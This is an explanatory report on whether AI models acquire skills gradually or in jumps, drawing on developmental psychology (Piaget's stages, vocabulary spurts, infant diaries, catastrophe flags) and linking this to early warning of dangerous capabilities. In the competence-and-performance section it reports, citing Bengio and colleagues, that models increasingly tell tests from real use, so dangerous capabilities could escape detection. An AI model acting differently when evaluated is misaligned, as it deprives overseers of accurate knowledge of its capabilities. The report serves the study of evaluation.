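# Do AI Models Acquire Skills Gradually or in Jumps? Tests from Developmental Science and the Early Warning of Dangerous Capabilities

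## What does it mean for a skill to arrive in a jump?

Large language models learn to predict text and, in doing so, pick up skills that nobody programmed into them, such as arithmetic, translation and coding. Some researchers think a skill can be absent from a model, or from a series of models, and then appear almost at once. Others think the skill grows steadily and only seems to jump because of how people measure it. Developmental psychologists have debated much the same question about children for decades, and some of the tests they developed to settle it can also be applied to AI models.

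The disagreement matters most for skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents state which protective measures a developer will take once its models reach certain thresholds. The thresholds concern what a model can do, whether or not anyone is selling it, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues, a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists.

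Such a scheme works only if someone notices the skill in time. If a hazardous skill grows gradually, testers should see a model do the task badly before they see one do it well, and the developer can prepare in between. If the skill arrives at once, one model can fail every test and its successor pass them all, so testers can infer little about the next model from a clean result. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain size. Developers would still have time to act if they could predict when a jump would come, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) attempts such forecasts for individual training runs.

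### How developers build and test a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model, developers start with random parameter values and use an algorithm to adjust them a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. A model's loss is its average prediction error on text, so lower is better. A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources that go into a model (parameters, data and computing power) and its performance, usually measured by loss.

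During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anyone who has the checkpoints can test the model as it was when each was saved. The random starting point of a training run is called its seed, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something hazardous or help a person do it. Some of these evaluations are slow. CSET describes a RAND Corporation trial in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. Designing and carrying out the trial took almost a year from the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

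### Sudden along which axis?

A skill can appear suddenly over training time, model scale or calendar time. To study training time, researchers compare checkpoints of a single model. To study model scale, they compare finished models that differ in size or in the computing power used to train them. To study calendar time, they compare the best models available at different dates, which may differ in size, data, training method and tools all at once. Bengio and colleagues make a claim about calendar time when they write that AI agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks by early 2026, compared with tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier.

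An invented example shows how different the same progress can look on different axes. Suppose the skill is converting dates into an obscure calendar, and the score is the share of dates a model converts correctly. A developer trains five models and releases two.

| Parameters | Score for most of the training run | Score a few hundred steps later, and to the end | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 20% | January, year one |
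| 2 billion | 0% | 35% | none |
| 4 billion | 0% | 50% | none |
| 8 billion | 0% | 65% | none |
| 16 billion | 0% | 80% | January, year three |

The skill appears suddenly during training in all five models. It improves gradually with model scale, gaining 15 points at each doubling. It looks sudden again over calendar time, because the public sees 20% and then, two years later, 80%. Another hypothetical skill could show the opposite pattern, gradual in training and sudden in scale. Models below 8 billion parameters would stay at zero, while an 8-billion-parameter model would improve slowly throughout its training run to 65%.

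These differences affect how much warning people get. In the table's example, an engineer watching the largest model train would have had almost no notice during the run, but could have guessed its final score from the four smaller models. A regulator who saw only the released models would have had no warning from either source. Real skills can also be sudden on more than one axis. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises both during training and across model sizes, while loss falls smoothly.

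### Mechanism, ability and score

Even with the axis settled, "sudden" can describe the learning mechanism, the ability or the score. The learning mechanism is the process that changes the learner, which in a language model is the repeated small adjustment of parameters. The ability is what the learner can do as a result, and the score is the number a test assigns to that ability. Small adjustments may still produce an abrupt change in ability, so the dispute is not settled by showing that training is incremental. An ability that grows steadily can also produce a sudden jump in the score, for instance if the test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

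In this report, a jump is any large rise in measured ability between two neighbouring measurements, whatever its cause. A jump is a transition if the learner itself has moved from one stable way of performing to another. A measurement artefact is a feature of the curve that comes from sampling, averaging or scoring rather than from the learner. In the table, the jump from 20% to 80% that the public sees is partly a sampling artefact, because nobody outside the company tested the models in between.

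People often infer the mechanism behind a change from the shape of its curve. *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) describes the example of the "vocabulary spurt". On the classic description, children learn words slowly until they know about 50, at around 18 months, and then switch sharply to a faster rate. Several theorists explained the switch by a major change in the child's thinking or grasp of language. In 2004, Ganger and Brent compared a logistic curve, an S-shape that can capture a distinct shift from slow to fast growth, with a quadratic curve, which simply keeps accelerating. The quadratic fitted better for most children. Something sudden may still have happened in these children's minds, but their word learning no longer shows a sudden change for it to explain.

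### Piaget's stages

The best-known claim of sudden change in children comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He held that thinking develops through four stages, always in the same order: sensorimotor (from birth to about 2 years), preoperational (2 to 7), concrete operational (7 to 11) and formal operational (from 11). These changes are plotted against the child's age, which is the nearest counterpart of training time in a single model.

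Piaget's conservation tasks show what he meant by a stage. An experimenter lays out two equal rows of chips, spreads one of them out, and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Preschoolers typically answer that the longer row has more, while children of 6 or 7 typically answer correctly. In Piaget's account, the older child has acquired operations, which are mental actions that can be reversed, such as imagining the chips pushed back together. These operations form one organised structure that the child uses for number, classification and ordering, so reaching a new stage involves much more than a better score. But *Stages in Theory and Experiment* points out that Piaget used "stage" both for grades of success on a task (failure, partial success, success) and for characteristic forms of thinking that follow one another in a fixed order.

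Psychologists came to doubt the theory mainly because the parts of a stage did not arrive together. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, concluded that children's behaviour changes gradually and at different rates in different domains, and that different children develop in different ways. Even closely related kinds of conservation develop years apart. Piaget himself put conservation of number at age 6 or 7, mass at 8 and weight at 10. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, also found little evidence for major stages of the kind Piaget proposed, but they pointed out that he had never claimed that all the abilities of a stage emerge in parallel, so low correlations between tasks do not refute him by themselves. The order in which the abilities emerge was harder to reconcile with his theory. He held that the concept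 of number develops partly from an understanding of classes, yet most children conserve number by 6 or 7 and only at 9 or 10 truly grasp that a bunch of roses and tulips must contain more flowers than roses.

This evidence undermines the idea of a single, general jump, but individual skills could still change suddenly. Fischer and Bullock kept a weaker notion of "levels", periods of rapid change across many domains, and saw four of them between the ages of 4 and 18. Later researchers looked for transitions task by task, using eight observable signs known as catastrophe flags.

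### Competence and performance

Critics also questioned what a failed test shows. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a learner can do under suitable conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular test. In one of Piaget's standard tasks, a child puts ten sticks in order of length. Gelman and Baillargeon report an experiment by Barbara Koslowski with 3- and 4-year-olds, many of whom did so badly with ten sticks that they were classed under the standard scheme as having no ability to order at all. Of these children, 75% could put four sticks in order, 81% could insert two new sticks into a row of four, and all could correct a stick in the wrong place.

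Anyone who tested children only with ten sticks would date the skill too late, and might confuse learning to handle a longer row with learning to order. The opposite mistake is to assume that a child who can order four sticks understands everything an older child does. Gelman and Baillargeon summed up the research as "Earlier competence? Yes. Full competence? Certainly not."

The same gap exists in language models, and testers try to close it by elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to draw out a model's best performance. Asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics without changing its parameters. A score can therefore jump from one date to the next because somebody found a better prompt, even though the model has not changed. CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present, but not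 that it is absent. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This problem has no obvious parallel in the stick task.

### Emergent abilities

The dispute over AI took its present form when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scores typically stayed near chance up to some threshold of scale and were well above chance beyond it. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.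 Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

The threshold depends on the model as well as the skill, as the two figures suggest. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance while the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

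One of their cases illustrates the value of a clean test. Word in Context is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance on it up to 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective might be the limit. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural change they had proposed, so a larger model was enough.

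CSET notes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues plainly intended both. Taken literally, it would cover a skill that improved slightly with each increase in model size. A tighter version adds that extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict the ability. The term is also now applied to change during training, not just differences between model sizes. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly *during training*.

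Wei and colleagues found that, on six of the benchmark tasks, loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps come from the choice of score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), an overview, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested because it may come from the choice of score.

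## How can measurement create a false jump or hide a real one?

The choice of score can distort a learning curve, and researchers who study children and animals have documented three other measurement errors that can do the same: testing too seldom, averaging over learners who change at different times, and adding many separate items into one total. Their studies follow learners over age or practice, but the same errors can occur when AI models are compared over training time, model scale or calendar time.

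### Testing too seldom

Parents usually remember one date on which their baby first stood or walked, as if the skill had appeared overnight. Adolph and colleagues compared this impression with daily records. At the end of each day, the parents of 11 infants filled in a checklist of 32 motor skills, marking each as present or absent according to strict definitions. Standing, for example, meant balancing for at least three seconds without holding on to anything. The diaries yielded 261 usable series, each following one skill in one infant.

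Only 15.7% of the series had a single abrupt change. In the rest, the skill switched between absent and present 3 to 72 times. One infant stood every day after first standing. Another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks before the pattern stabilized.

The researchers then simulated collecting data less often. They kept every second day of each diary, then every third, and so on up to every 31st, and assumed that nothing changed between the days they kept. They repeated this for every possible starting day so that the result would not depend on which one they chose.

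| Days between observations | Share of the variable series that looked like a single step | Average number of switches, all series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 11.74 |
| 7 | 51.2% | 2.51 |
| About 30 | 91.4% | 1.20 |

With monthly observations, 92.7% of all 261 series looked like steps. Most of the distortion already appeared at short intervals. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) reports from the same data that observing every other day caught only 57% of the switches. At intervals of about two weeks, the infant who had switched 21 times looked the same as the one who had switched once.

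Sparse observation also caused errors in estimating when a skill began. With observations 30 days apart, the estimated age of onset was off by 15 days on average and by 109 days at worst, and 59% of the estimates were too late.

The fluctuations in the parents' diaries are probably real, at least for motor skills. Eight of the 11 infants had parents who were professors or doctoral students in psychology or anthropology, which makes careless recording less likely. Adolph and colleagues also cite a separate study of 95 less specialised parents, in which experimenters who had not seen the diaries visited the homes and got matching results on 11 of 12 measures. The most likely mistake, ticking a skill today because the baby did it yesterday, would remove switches from the record. The researchers suggest that an infant's best performance rises over the weeks but varies from day to day, so for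 a while it is sometimes above the pass mark and sometimes below it.

Sparse sampling makes an unsettled period, in which a skill comes and goes, look like a single step. Suppose an infant fails a pass/fail test at every visit before this period and passes at every visit after it. If no visit or only one falls inside the period, the record contains exactly one switch, whichever way the one visit turns out. A researcher needs at least two visits inside the period to have any chance of seeing the skill appear and disappear again.

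With graded quantities such as height, sparse sampling can instead hide bursts that are small and frequent compared with the interval between measurements. Imagine an infant who grows 1 centimetre on one day of each month and not at all on the others. Someone who measures the infant monthly and joins the points will draw a straight line showing growth of about a third of a millimetre every day, because the line spreads each burst over the whole month. A graded score can still jump under sparse sampling if nearly all the change happens between two measurements, as with the invented company that released one model at 20% and the next at 80%.

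### Do infants grow in bursts?

Real infants may grow somewhat like the imaginary one. Lampl, Veldhuis and Johnson (1992), in *Saltation and stasis*, measured the body length of 31 infants during their first 21 months, 10 of them weekly, 18 twice a week and 3 daily. They found bursts of 0.5 to 2.5 centimetres, separated by 2 to 63 days with no measurable growth, and concluded that 90 to 95% of infancy is free of growth. The smooth curves on a paediatrician's chart come from measurements taken months apart. According to Adolph and colleagues, reducing the daily data to weekly observations keeps the bursts but makes them look fewer and larger, with longer pauses between them.

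Other researchers disputed the finding, and Heinrichs, Munson and colleagues (1995) debated it with Lampl's group in *Patterns of human growth*, published in the journal *Science*. The obvious worry is measurement error. Babies grow about 25 centimetres in their first year, or 0.7 millimetres a day, and nobody can measure a wriggling baby that precisely. Suppose an analyst ignores any rise of less than 5 millimetres as possible error. A baby who grew steadily would then seem not to grow for about a week, and then to grow 5 millimetres at once.

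The smallest bursts in the 1992 data are about that size, so error could plausibly explain some of them. Error is less likely to explain a burst of 2.5 centimetres, or a pause of 63 days, during which a baby growing steadily should gain about 2 centimetres even at the slower pace of the second year. The estimate that growth is absent 90 to 95% of the time seems the weakest part of the claim, because "no measurable growth" includes any growth too slow for the instrument to detect.

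Several researchers hoped to use the distribution of daily gains to settle whether babies grow in bursts. If they do, the gains should form two clusters, one near zero and one much higher, or at least have a long right tail. *Is growth saltatory?* (Johnson, Veldhuis and Lampl, 1996) examined how well such distributions can distinguish bursts from steady growth. One difficulty follows from the numbers above. If a baby grows on only one day in ten or twenty, the upper cluster will contain few observations, and measurement errors nearly as large as the bursts will blur it into the lower one. The same difficulty arises when looking for two clusters in test scores.

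A better instrument would help more than a better analysis. Adolph and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Noonan and others, including Lampl. The team implanted a sensor across the growth plate of a leg bone in lambs and read it every 167 seconds for three weeks. About 90% of the bone's growth happened while the lambs were lying down, although they spent only a little over half their time that way. This makes pauses in growth more believable, but lambs are not babies, and a pause while standing is much shorter than a pause of weeks. A 2021 review, *Interactions between Growth of Muscle and Stature*, still treats growth in bursts as a possibility and says that almost all paediatric studies of growth ignore it.

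### Can one test too often?

Frequent testing costs money and picks up fluctuations unrelated to learning. Adolph and colleagues give the example of a settled skill that a child shows on 95% of days. Over 100 days, the skill will be absent on about five, producing around ten switches between present and absent even though nothing is developing. A researcher could mistake these switches for an unsettled period. Testing less often would hide them, but it would also hide a real unsettled period. It is better to collect dense data and smooth it afterwards, for instance by plotting a 15-day moving average, because researchers can't recover the days they didn't test.

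Repeated testing can also change the learner, since a child who meets the same puzzle every day may learn the answer or get bored. Adolph and Robinson think this matters little for walking or talking but more for experimental tasks. Repeated testing doesn't change a saved checkpoint of a language model, because its parameters stay the same however many questions a tester asks.

Adolph and Robinson recommend that researchers who can't test daily throughout a study first test at wide intervals to find two dates between which the skill changed, then test more often between those dates. The frequent testing should start well before the apparent onset, because widely spaced tests tend to date the onset late. A developer with stored checkpoints can do this after the fact, but researchers can't go back and test a child at an earlier age.

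### Averaging over learners

The second error hides sudden change. Suppose ten learners practise a task for ten sessions. Each scores 0% until some session and 100% from then on. The first learner makes this jump in session 1, the second in session 2, and so on. The group average rises by exactly 10 points a session, although no learner ever scored between 0% and 100%.

Now take ten other learners who all improve by 10 points every session. Their average is the same line.

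| Session | Scores of the sudden learners | Scores of the gradual learners | Average in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | two at 100%, eight at 0% | all at 20% | 20% |
| 5 | five at 100%, five at 0% | all at 50% | 50% |
| 8 | eight at 100%, two at 0% | all at 80% | 80% |

Anyone who sees only the last column cannot tell the groups apart. If most of the sudden learners had jumped near the middle, their average would have followed an S-shaped curve instead. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that an average curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015) applies his warning to people who learn to sort objects by a rule. Each person may discover the rule all at once, but the average rises slowly because it mixes people who have found the rule with people who have not.

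Psychologists knew about the problem before Estes. *Slow or sudden* (2022), a review for neuroscientists, traces this awareness to Krechevsky, who in the 1930s insisted on studying each animal separately. Most researchers instead moved to larger experiments with small animals, averaged the results, and came to think of this kind of learning as slow and gradual. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual records from several standard conditioning experiments with pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. Individual animals typically went from the untrained level of responding to the trained level abruptly, often in close to a single step, so the smooth group curve was largely an artefact of averaging.

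Not every animal fits this description. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, studied rats learning to approach a food dispenser. Following the method that Gallistel's group had suggested, he fitted a separate curve to each rat, using Weibull functions, which can range from a slow rise to a near-step. The rats often did nothing for a while and then increased their responding fairly gradually.

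Harris also found that a second account fitted each rat's data equally well. In this account, learning grows from the first trial, fastest at the start, but the rat does not respond until learning passes a threshold. The early period without responses would then be a time of rapid, hidden learning. Looking at individuals therefore removes the averaging artefact but does not reveal the mechanism, because an abrupt individual curve could still come from gradual learning and a threshold for responding.

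A common remedy is to line learners up by the moment each one reached some criterion before averaging their results. This would restore the step in the example above, but it can also create a false one. If the criterion is the first run of five correct answers, the answer just before the run must be wrong, or the run would have started earlier, and the five answers in the run are right by definition. Even a learner who improved very slowly will show a jump from 0% to 100% at that point. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of answers to choose the moment and plotting another.

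Averaging scores across learners can hide jumps, but it cannot create a jump that no learner had if the same learners take the test each time. The average cannot rise by 30 points between two sessions unless at least one learner rose by 30 points or more. If the group changes, the average can jump without anyone improving. For example, if five learners score 20% and five score 80%, the average is 50%, but it becomes 80% if the weaker five drop out. Studies that compare different children at different ages carry a similar risk, and so do comparisons of AI systems released in different years. Within one model design, averaging over random seeds can hide jumps just as averaging over animals does.

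### Adding many items into one total

A vocabulary is a total of thousands of separate words, and a benchmark score is a total of separate questions. Such totals can mislead, as research on the vocabulary spurt shows. Researchers used to identify a spurt by a threshold such as ten new words in two and a half weeks, and by that rule Goldfield and Reznick found spurts in 13 of 18 children in 1990. Ganger and Brent, in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (2004), object that every child who will eventually know 60,000 words must cross such a threshold, whether learning speeds up suddenly or gradually. A child may also cross it by learning a dozen animal names on a trip to the zoo, without any change in the ability to learn words.

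The logistic and quadratic curves that Ganger and Brent compared relate the number of new words a day to the number of words the child already knows, *x*:

- logistic: rate = *a* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *c*)))
- quadratic: rate = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*

In the logistic formula, the rate starts low, climbs fastest at an inflection point where the child knows *c* words, and levels off at *a*. A switch from slow to fast learning must have an inflection point, which a quadratic curve lacks. Both formulas have three adjustable numbers, so neither has an unfair advantage in flexibility. A child counted as having a spurt only if the inflection point fell between 20 and 90 words and the data were at least 100 times more probable under the logistic curve than under the quadratic.

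The main sample was 20 children, all twins, whose parents had written down their words every day. Nine had an inflection point in the right range, but only four passed the whole test, and a fifth was borderline. Twins might be unusual, so Ganger and Brent also reanalysed data from 17 of Goldfield and Reznick's children, and found one spurt and one borderline case. The diary of a girl called Keren, an often-cited example, did not pass. In total, 5 of 38 children had a spurt, or 7 with the borderline cases. A further search up to 150 words, in a partly overlapping sample, found no spurts later than 91 words.

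These counts are good evidence against a universal spurt, but weaker evidence that the other 31 children learned gradually. The test requires strong evidence of a spurt and classifies every other case as no spurt, even when the data are inconclusive. One child in Goldfield and Reznick's study had an inflection point at exactly 50 words, and the logistic curve accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the data, compared with 97.5% for the quadratic. That child still counted as having no spurt because the difference was too small to reach the required odds.

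Dandurand and Shultz (2011), in *A Fresh Look at Vocabulary Spurts*, fitted a flexible smooth curve to the vocabulary of each of the same 20 twins and looked for periods when growth sped up and then slowed by more than chance would explain. They found between one and six spurts per child, with an average of three. With less smoothing, the average rose to 6.5. The average curve for all 20 children had two spurts, which bore little relation to those of any individual child.

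The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ganger and Brent were looking for a lasting switch to a faster rate, while Dandurand and Shultz's later method detects temporary bursts and by design excludes lasting switches. A burst of new words from a zoo trip would count as a spurt only in the later analysis. The two studies also treated missing days differently, which may have affected the results. Ganger and Brent filled them with an average of the surrounding days, because a gap in a diary can look like a spurt when the parent starts writing again. Dandurand and Shultz assumed that the child learned nothing on those days, which could create such false spurts, although their heavy smoothing should have reduced the effect. Children's word learning does seem to be bumpy, but the bumps may not reflect anything about their minds. Dandurand and Shultz themselves warn that health, mood and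 surroundings could produce them.

Even when a child's vocabulary growth speeds up sharply and stays fast, the way the child learns need not have changed. McMurray, in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007), simulated a learner with 10,000 words to acquire. Every word gained one point at each time step, and the learner knew a word once its points reached that word's threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve, with a few easy words, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. The learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps, or about 0.6 per step, and 3,966 in the next 600, or about 6.6 per step, even though points accumulated at the same rate throughout.

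The reason is that all the words progress at once. The number acquired between two moments equals the number whose thresholds lie between those moments:

words acquired between *t*₁ and *t*₂ = ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *t*₁ to *t*₂,

where *f*(*t*) is the number of words per time step with a threshold near *t*. The total therefore grows fastest when the learner reaches the most common level of difficulty. It accelerates whenever easy words are scarcer than harder ones. McMurray found acceleration even in a version where each new word made the remaining ones more difficult to learn.

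The result depends on the spread of difficulty, and the true spread is open to dispute. Dandurand and Shultz report an objection by Mayor and Plunkett (2010), who assumed that all words are equally hard and differ only in how often a child hears them. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a child needs a fixed number of hearings to learn any word, the hundredth most common word takes a hundred times as long to learn as the first. The number of known words then grows at a constant rate. Learning did accelerate in McMurray's own simulations with real word frequencies, but he measured difficulty by the logarithm of frequency, which gives a different spread. His model shows that acceleration is not proof of a new mechanism, though children may still have one.

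The simulation also contains an abrupt change that the total hides. Each word goes from unknown to known in a single step when its points cross the threshold, even though the points rise steadily and the total vocabulary curves upwards. A test designer can choose which of these patterns people see. Even for the same learner, a test whose questions are all about equally hard will tend to give a steep curve, and one whose questions range from trivial to very hard will give a shallow one.

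### What to ask of any learning curve

- **How far apart are the measurements, compared with the time the change takes?** Fewer than two measurements inside the period of change cannot reveal whether the skill came and went.
- **Is the score pass/fail or graded?** Sparse pass/fail data exaggerate steps, while sparse graded data can hide bursts.
- **How much would the score vary if someone tested the same learner twice at the same moment?** Steady growth smaller than this error can look like a series of pauses and bursts.
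- **Does the curve describe one learner or an average?** If it is an average, look at the individual curves, and check that the same learners took part throughout.
- **How many separate items make up the score, and how hard is each?** Plot some of them singly before explaining a bend in the total.
- **Does the result survive a different amount of smoothing, or another way of filling gaps?** The count of vocabulary spurts in the same 20 children more than doubled when the analysts smoothed less.
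- **Could these data have shown the opposite pattern?** Monthly pass/fail visits would have made most of the infants' skills look sudden whether or not they were.

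## How do developmental scientists test for a real change of stage?

When a child's learning curve rises steeply and measurement error cannot explain it, the child may have switched from one stable way of thinking to another, or may just have improved very fast. The psychologist Charles Brainerd argued in 1978 that nobody can tell these two apart, which would make Piaget's stages untestable. *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory* (Raijmakers and Molenaar, 2004) describes his objection and the answer that several researchers took from catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a gradual change in conditions can push a system abruptly from one stable state to another.

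Two of those researchers, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar, proposed a set of tests in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992). The tests depend on what happens halfway through the change, which van der Maas illustrates in a later textbook, *Complex systems research in Psychology* (2024), by imagining that conditions are frozen while performance is still rising. If growth is continuous, the learner stays at the intermediate level, but in a transition that level is unstable, so the learner moves on to a stable one. Unless someone intervenes in this way, the two kinds of change can produce curves that look identical, so researchers need evidence other than the curve.

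The change in question runs over a child's age or practice, though some of the experiments also vary the task within a single sitting.

### The cusp model

A business card shows the idea. If you squeeze it between finger and thumb so that it bows to one side, then push the middle sideways, the card resists, snaps to the other side, and stays there when you stop pushing. If you don't squeeze it, the card follows your finger smoothly and returns to the middle when you stop pushing.

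The simplest equation in catastrophe theory that produces such snaps is the cusp:

V = X⁴/4 − aX²/2 − bX

X is the state of the system, and *a* and *b* are conditions that change gradually. V works like the height of a landscape. A ball on it rolls downhill and comes to rest in a valley, where the slope is zero:

X³ − aX − b = 0

*Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, a 1995 chapter by van der Maas and Molenaar, applies the cusp to Piaget's conservation tasks. X is how well a child understands that pouring water into another glass does not change the amount. The child's answer depends on two opposing forces: perceptual misleadingness, which is the pull of the taller column of water, and cognitive capacity, which the chapter defines only loosely. Roughly, *b* is capacity minus misleadingness, and *a* is their sum. A high *a* therefore means strong forces on both sides, like a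 tight squeeze on the card.

With *a* at 3, as *b* rises slowly from −3, X rises from −2.1 and reaches −1 when *b* reaches 2. The equation is then (X + 1)²(X − 2) = 0. The valley at −1 disappears, leaving only the one at 2, so the child jumps from −1 to 2. If *b* then falls, the child stays in the upper valley until *b* goes below −2, then drops from 1 to −2.

| *b* | X while *b* is rising | X while *b* is falling |
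|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

This difference between the way up and the way down is called hysteresis. When *b* is between −2 and 2, the child's state depends on where the child started as well as on the conditions. The equation has a third solution in this range (X = 0 when *b* is 0, for example), but it is unstable because it lies at the top of the hill between the valleys.

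If *a* is −3 instead, there is only one valley for every value of *b*. X then rises smoothly from −0.6 to 0.6 as *b* goes from −2 to 2, and returns along the same path when *b* goes back. In general, two valleys exist only where 27b² is less than 4a³. The same equation therefore covers both gradual and sudden development, and development can be sudden even when the conditions change gradually.

The equation does not specify how *a* and *b* change as a child grows up, so van der Maas and Molenaar had to add an assumption. They suppose that misleadingness and capacity both start low, then misleadingness rises, then capacity rises, and finally misleadingness falls. This fits the results of conservation tests, in which very young children answer at chance level, 4- to 6-year-olds do worse than chance because they reliably pick the taller column, and older children do better than chance. But van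 der Maas and Molenaar chose the assumption with this pattern in mind, so the fit is weak support for it, and they call their model preliminary.

### The eight catastrophe flags

In 1981, Robert Gilmore, who wrote a textbook on catastrophe theory, derived eight observable signs of a transition. Researchers can check most of them without knowing what *a* and *b* are.

| Flag | What an observer would see | Can fast, continuous change produce it? |
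|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Performance moves quickly from one level to another | Yes |
| Bimodality | Scores pile up at two values with few between them | Yes |
| Inaccessibility | Learners cannot settle at a level in between | No |
| Hysteresis | Learners switch up at one level of a condition and back down at a lower level | No, but slow responding can imitate it |
| Divergence | As *a* rises, learners who were nearly alike split into high and low performers | No |
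| Anomalous variance | Performance fluctuates unusually, and odd intermediate answers appear | Disputable |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has an unusually large effect | Disputable |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes unusually long | Disputable |

Sudden jumps and bimodality are the easiest flags to look for, but they are the weakest evidence of a real change of stage. A fast continuous rise also produces two clusters of scores, because few children are in the middle of it at any one time. Van der Maas and Molenaar treat both flags as necessary but not sufficient, so the absence of either one still counts against a change of stage. Conservation scores do form two clusters in data that Peter Bentler published in 1970 on 560 children aged 4 to 8, and the balance between the clusters shifts with age. Arithmetic scores seem not to, since van der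 Maas writes in his textbook that he has often looked for two clusters in measures of arithmetic learning and never found convincing ones.

Inaccessibility is better evidence, and a 2011 experiment by Dutilh and colleagues shows how to test it. Participants decided whether strings of letters were words. When people have to hurry on such a task, their accuracy eventually falls from almost 100% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The experimenters rewarded participants mainly for finishing close to 75% correct. If accuracy depended smoothly on speed, participants could have found a pace that gave 75%, but they switched back and forth between fast guessing and careful answering.

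Hysteresis is also strong evidence, but noise can hide it and slow responses can mimic it. In a noisy system, random fluctuations push the system into its new state early, so the jumps up and down happen at about the same point. Catastrophe theorists call this the Maxwell convention, so a real transition can occur without visible hysteresis. People who are slow to report a change will seem to switch late in both directions. Ploeger, van der Maas and Hartelman dealt with this delay in a 2002 study of perceived motion. Viewers answered only after each sequence had ended, and the experimenters varied the length of the sequences to find out when the switch had happened.

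Van der Maas and Molenaar also consider the last three flags unique to transitions, or nearly unique, but the cusp equation gives a reason to doubt this. All three arise when the floor of a valley is nearly flat, so that a small push moves the ball a long way and it returns slowly. The strength of the pull back to the bottom is 3*X*² − *a*. When *b* is 0 and *a* is −3, the bottom is at *X* = 0 and the strength is 3. When *a* is −0.1, the strength is only 0.1, so recovery takes 30 times as long, yet there is still only one valley and no jump can occur. These flags do rule out a simpler kind of continuous growth, in which the valley moves quickly but keeps its shape. Some researchers hope to use them as early warnings of a transition, which is a separate problem.

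Anomalous variance is also hard to interpret when the test consists of pass/fail items, because scores fluctuate most when a child solves about half the items, even if the child is improving slowly and smoothly. If a child has probability *p* of solving each of six items independently, the variance of the total is 6*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.54 for a child who solves 10% of items and 1.5 for one who solves half.

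### Watching children learn to conserve

The traditional conservation test requires an experimenter, real glasses and an interview, which made frequent testing impractical, so van der Maas and Molenaar built a version that children could take alone on a classroom computer. The screen showed two glasses of water, then one being poured into a third. The child pressed a key to choose the glass with more water, or to answer that the amounts were equal.

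In some problems the amounts were equal but ended up at different heights. In others they were unequal but ended up at the same height, so a child could not pass by always answering "equal". A few problems without a misleading cue served to catch children who were guessing. When 94 children took both this test and a traditional one, the two tests agreed on whether the child conserved in 79 cases.

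In the main study, 101 children aged 6 to 10 took the computer test in 11 sessions over seven months. Forty-two judged by height in at least one session and never showed the conservers' pattern of answers. Twenty showed the conservers' pattern in at least one session and never judged by height, and 8 mostly guessed or used irrelevant strategies. The other 31 showed both patterns at some point, which made them potentially transitional. Of these 31 children, 24 had a sharp rise in score between two sessions, within about three weeks. The average scores of the other 70 children barely changed.

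The researchers lined up the curves of the 24 children at the moment of the jump and found that a simple step fit the scores better than a very flexible smooth curve. This result is weaker than it looks because they had picked children whose scores rose sharply, and lining up curves in this way can create a false step. The count of 24 out of 31 is better evidence, although nearly a quarter of all session results were missing, which may have hidden some intermediate scores.

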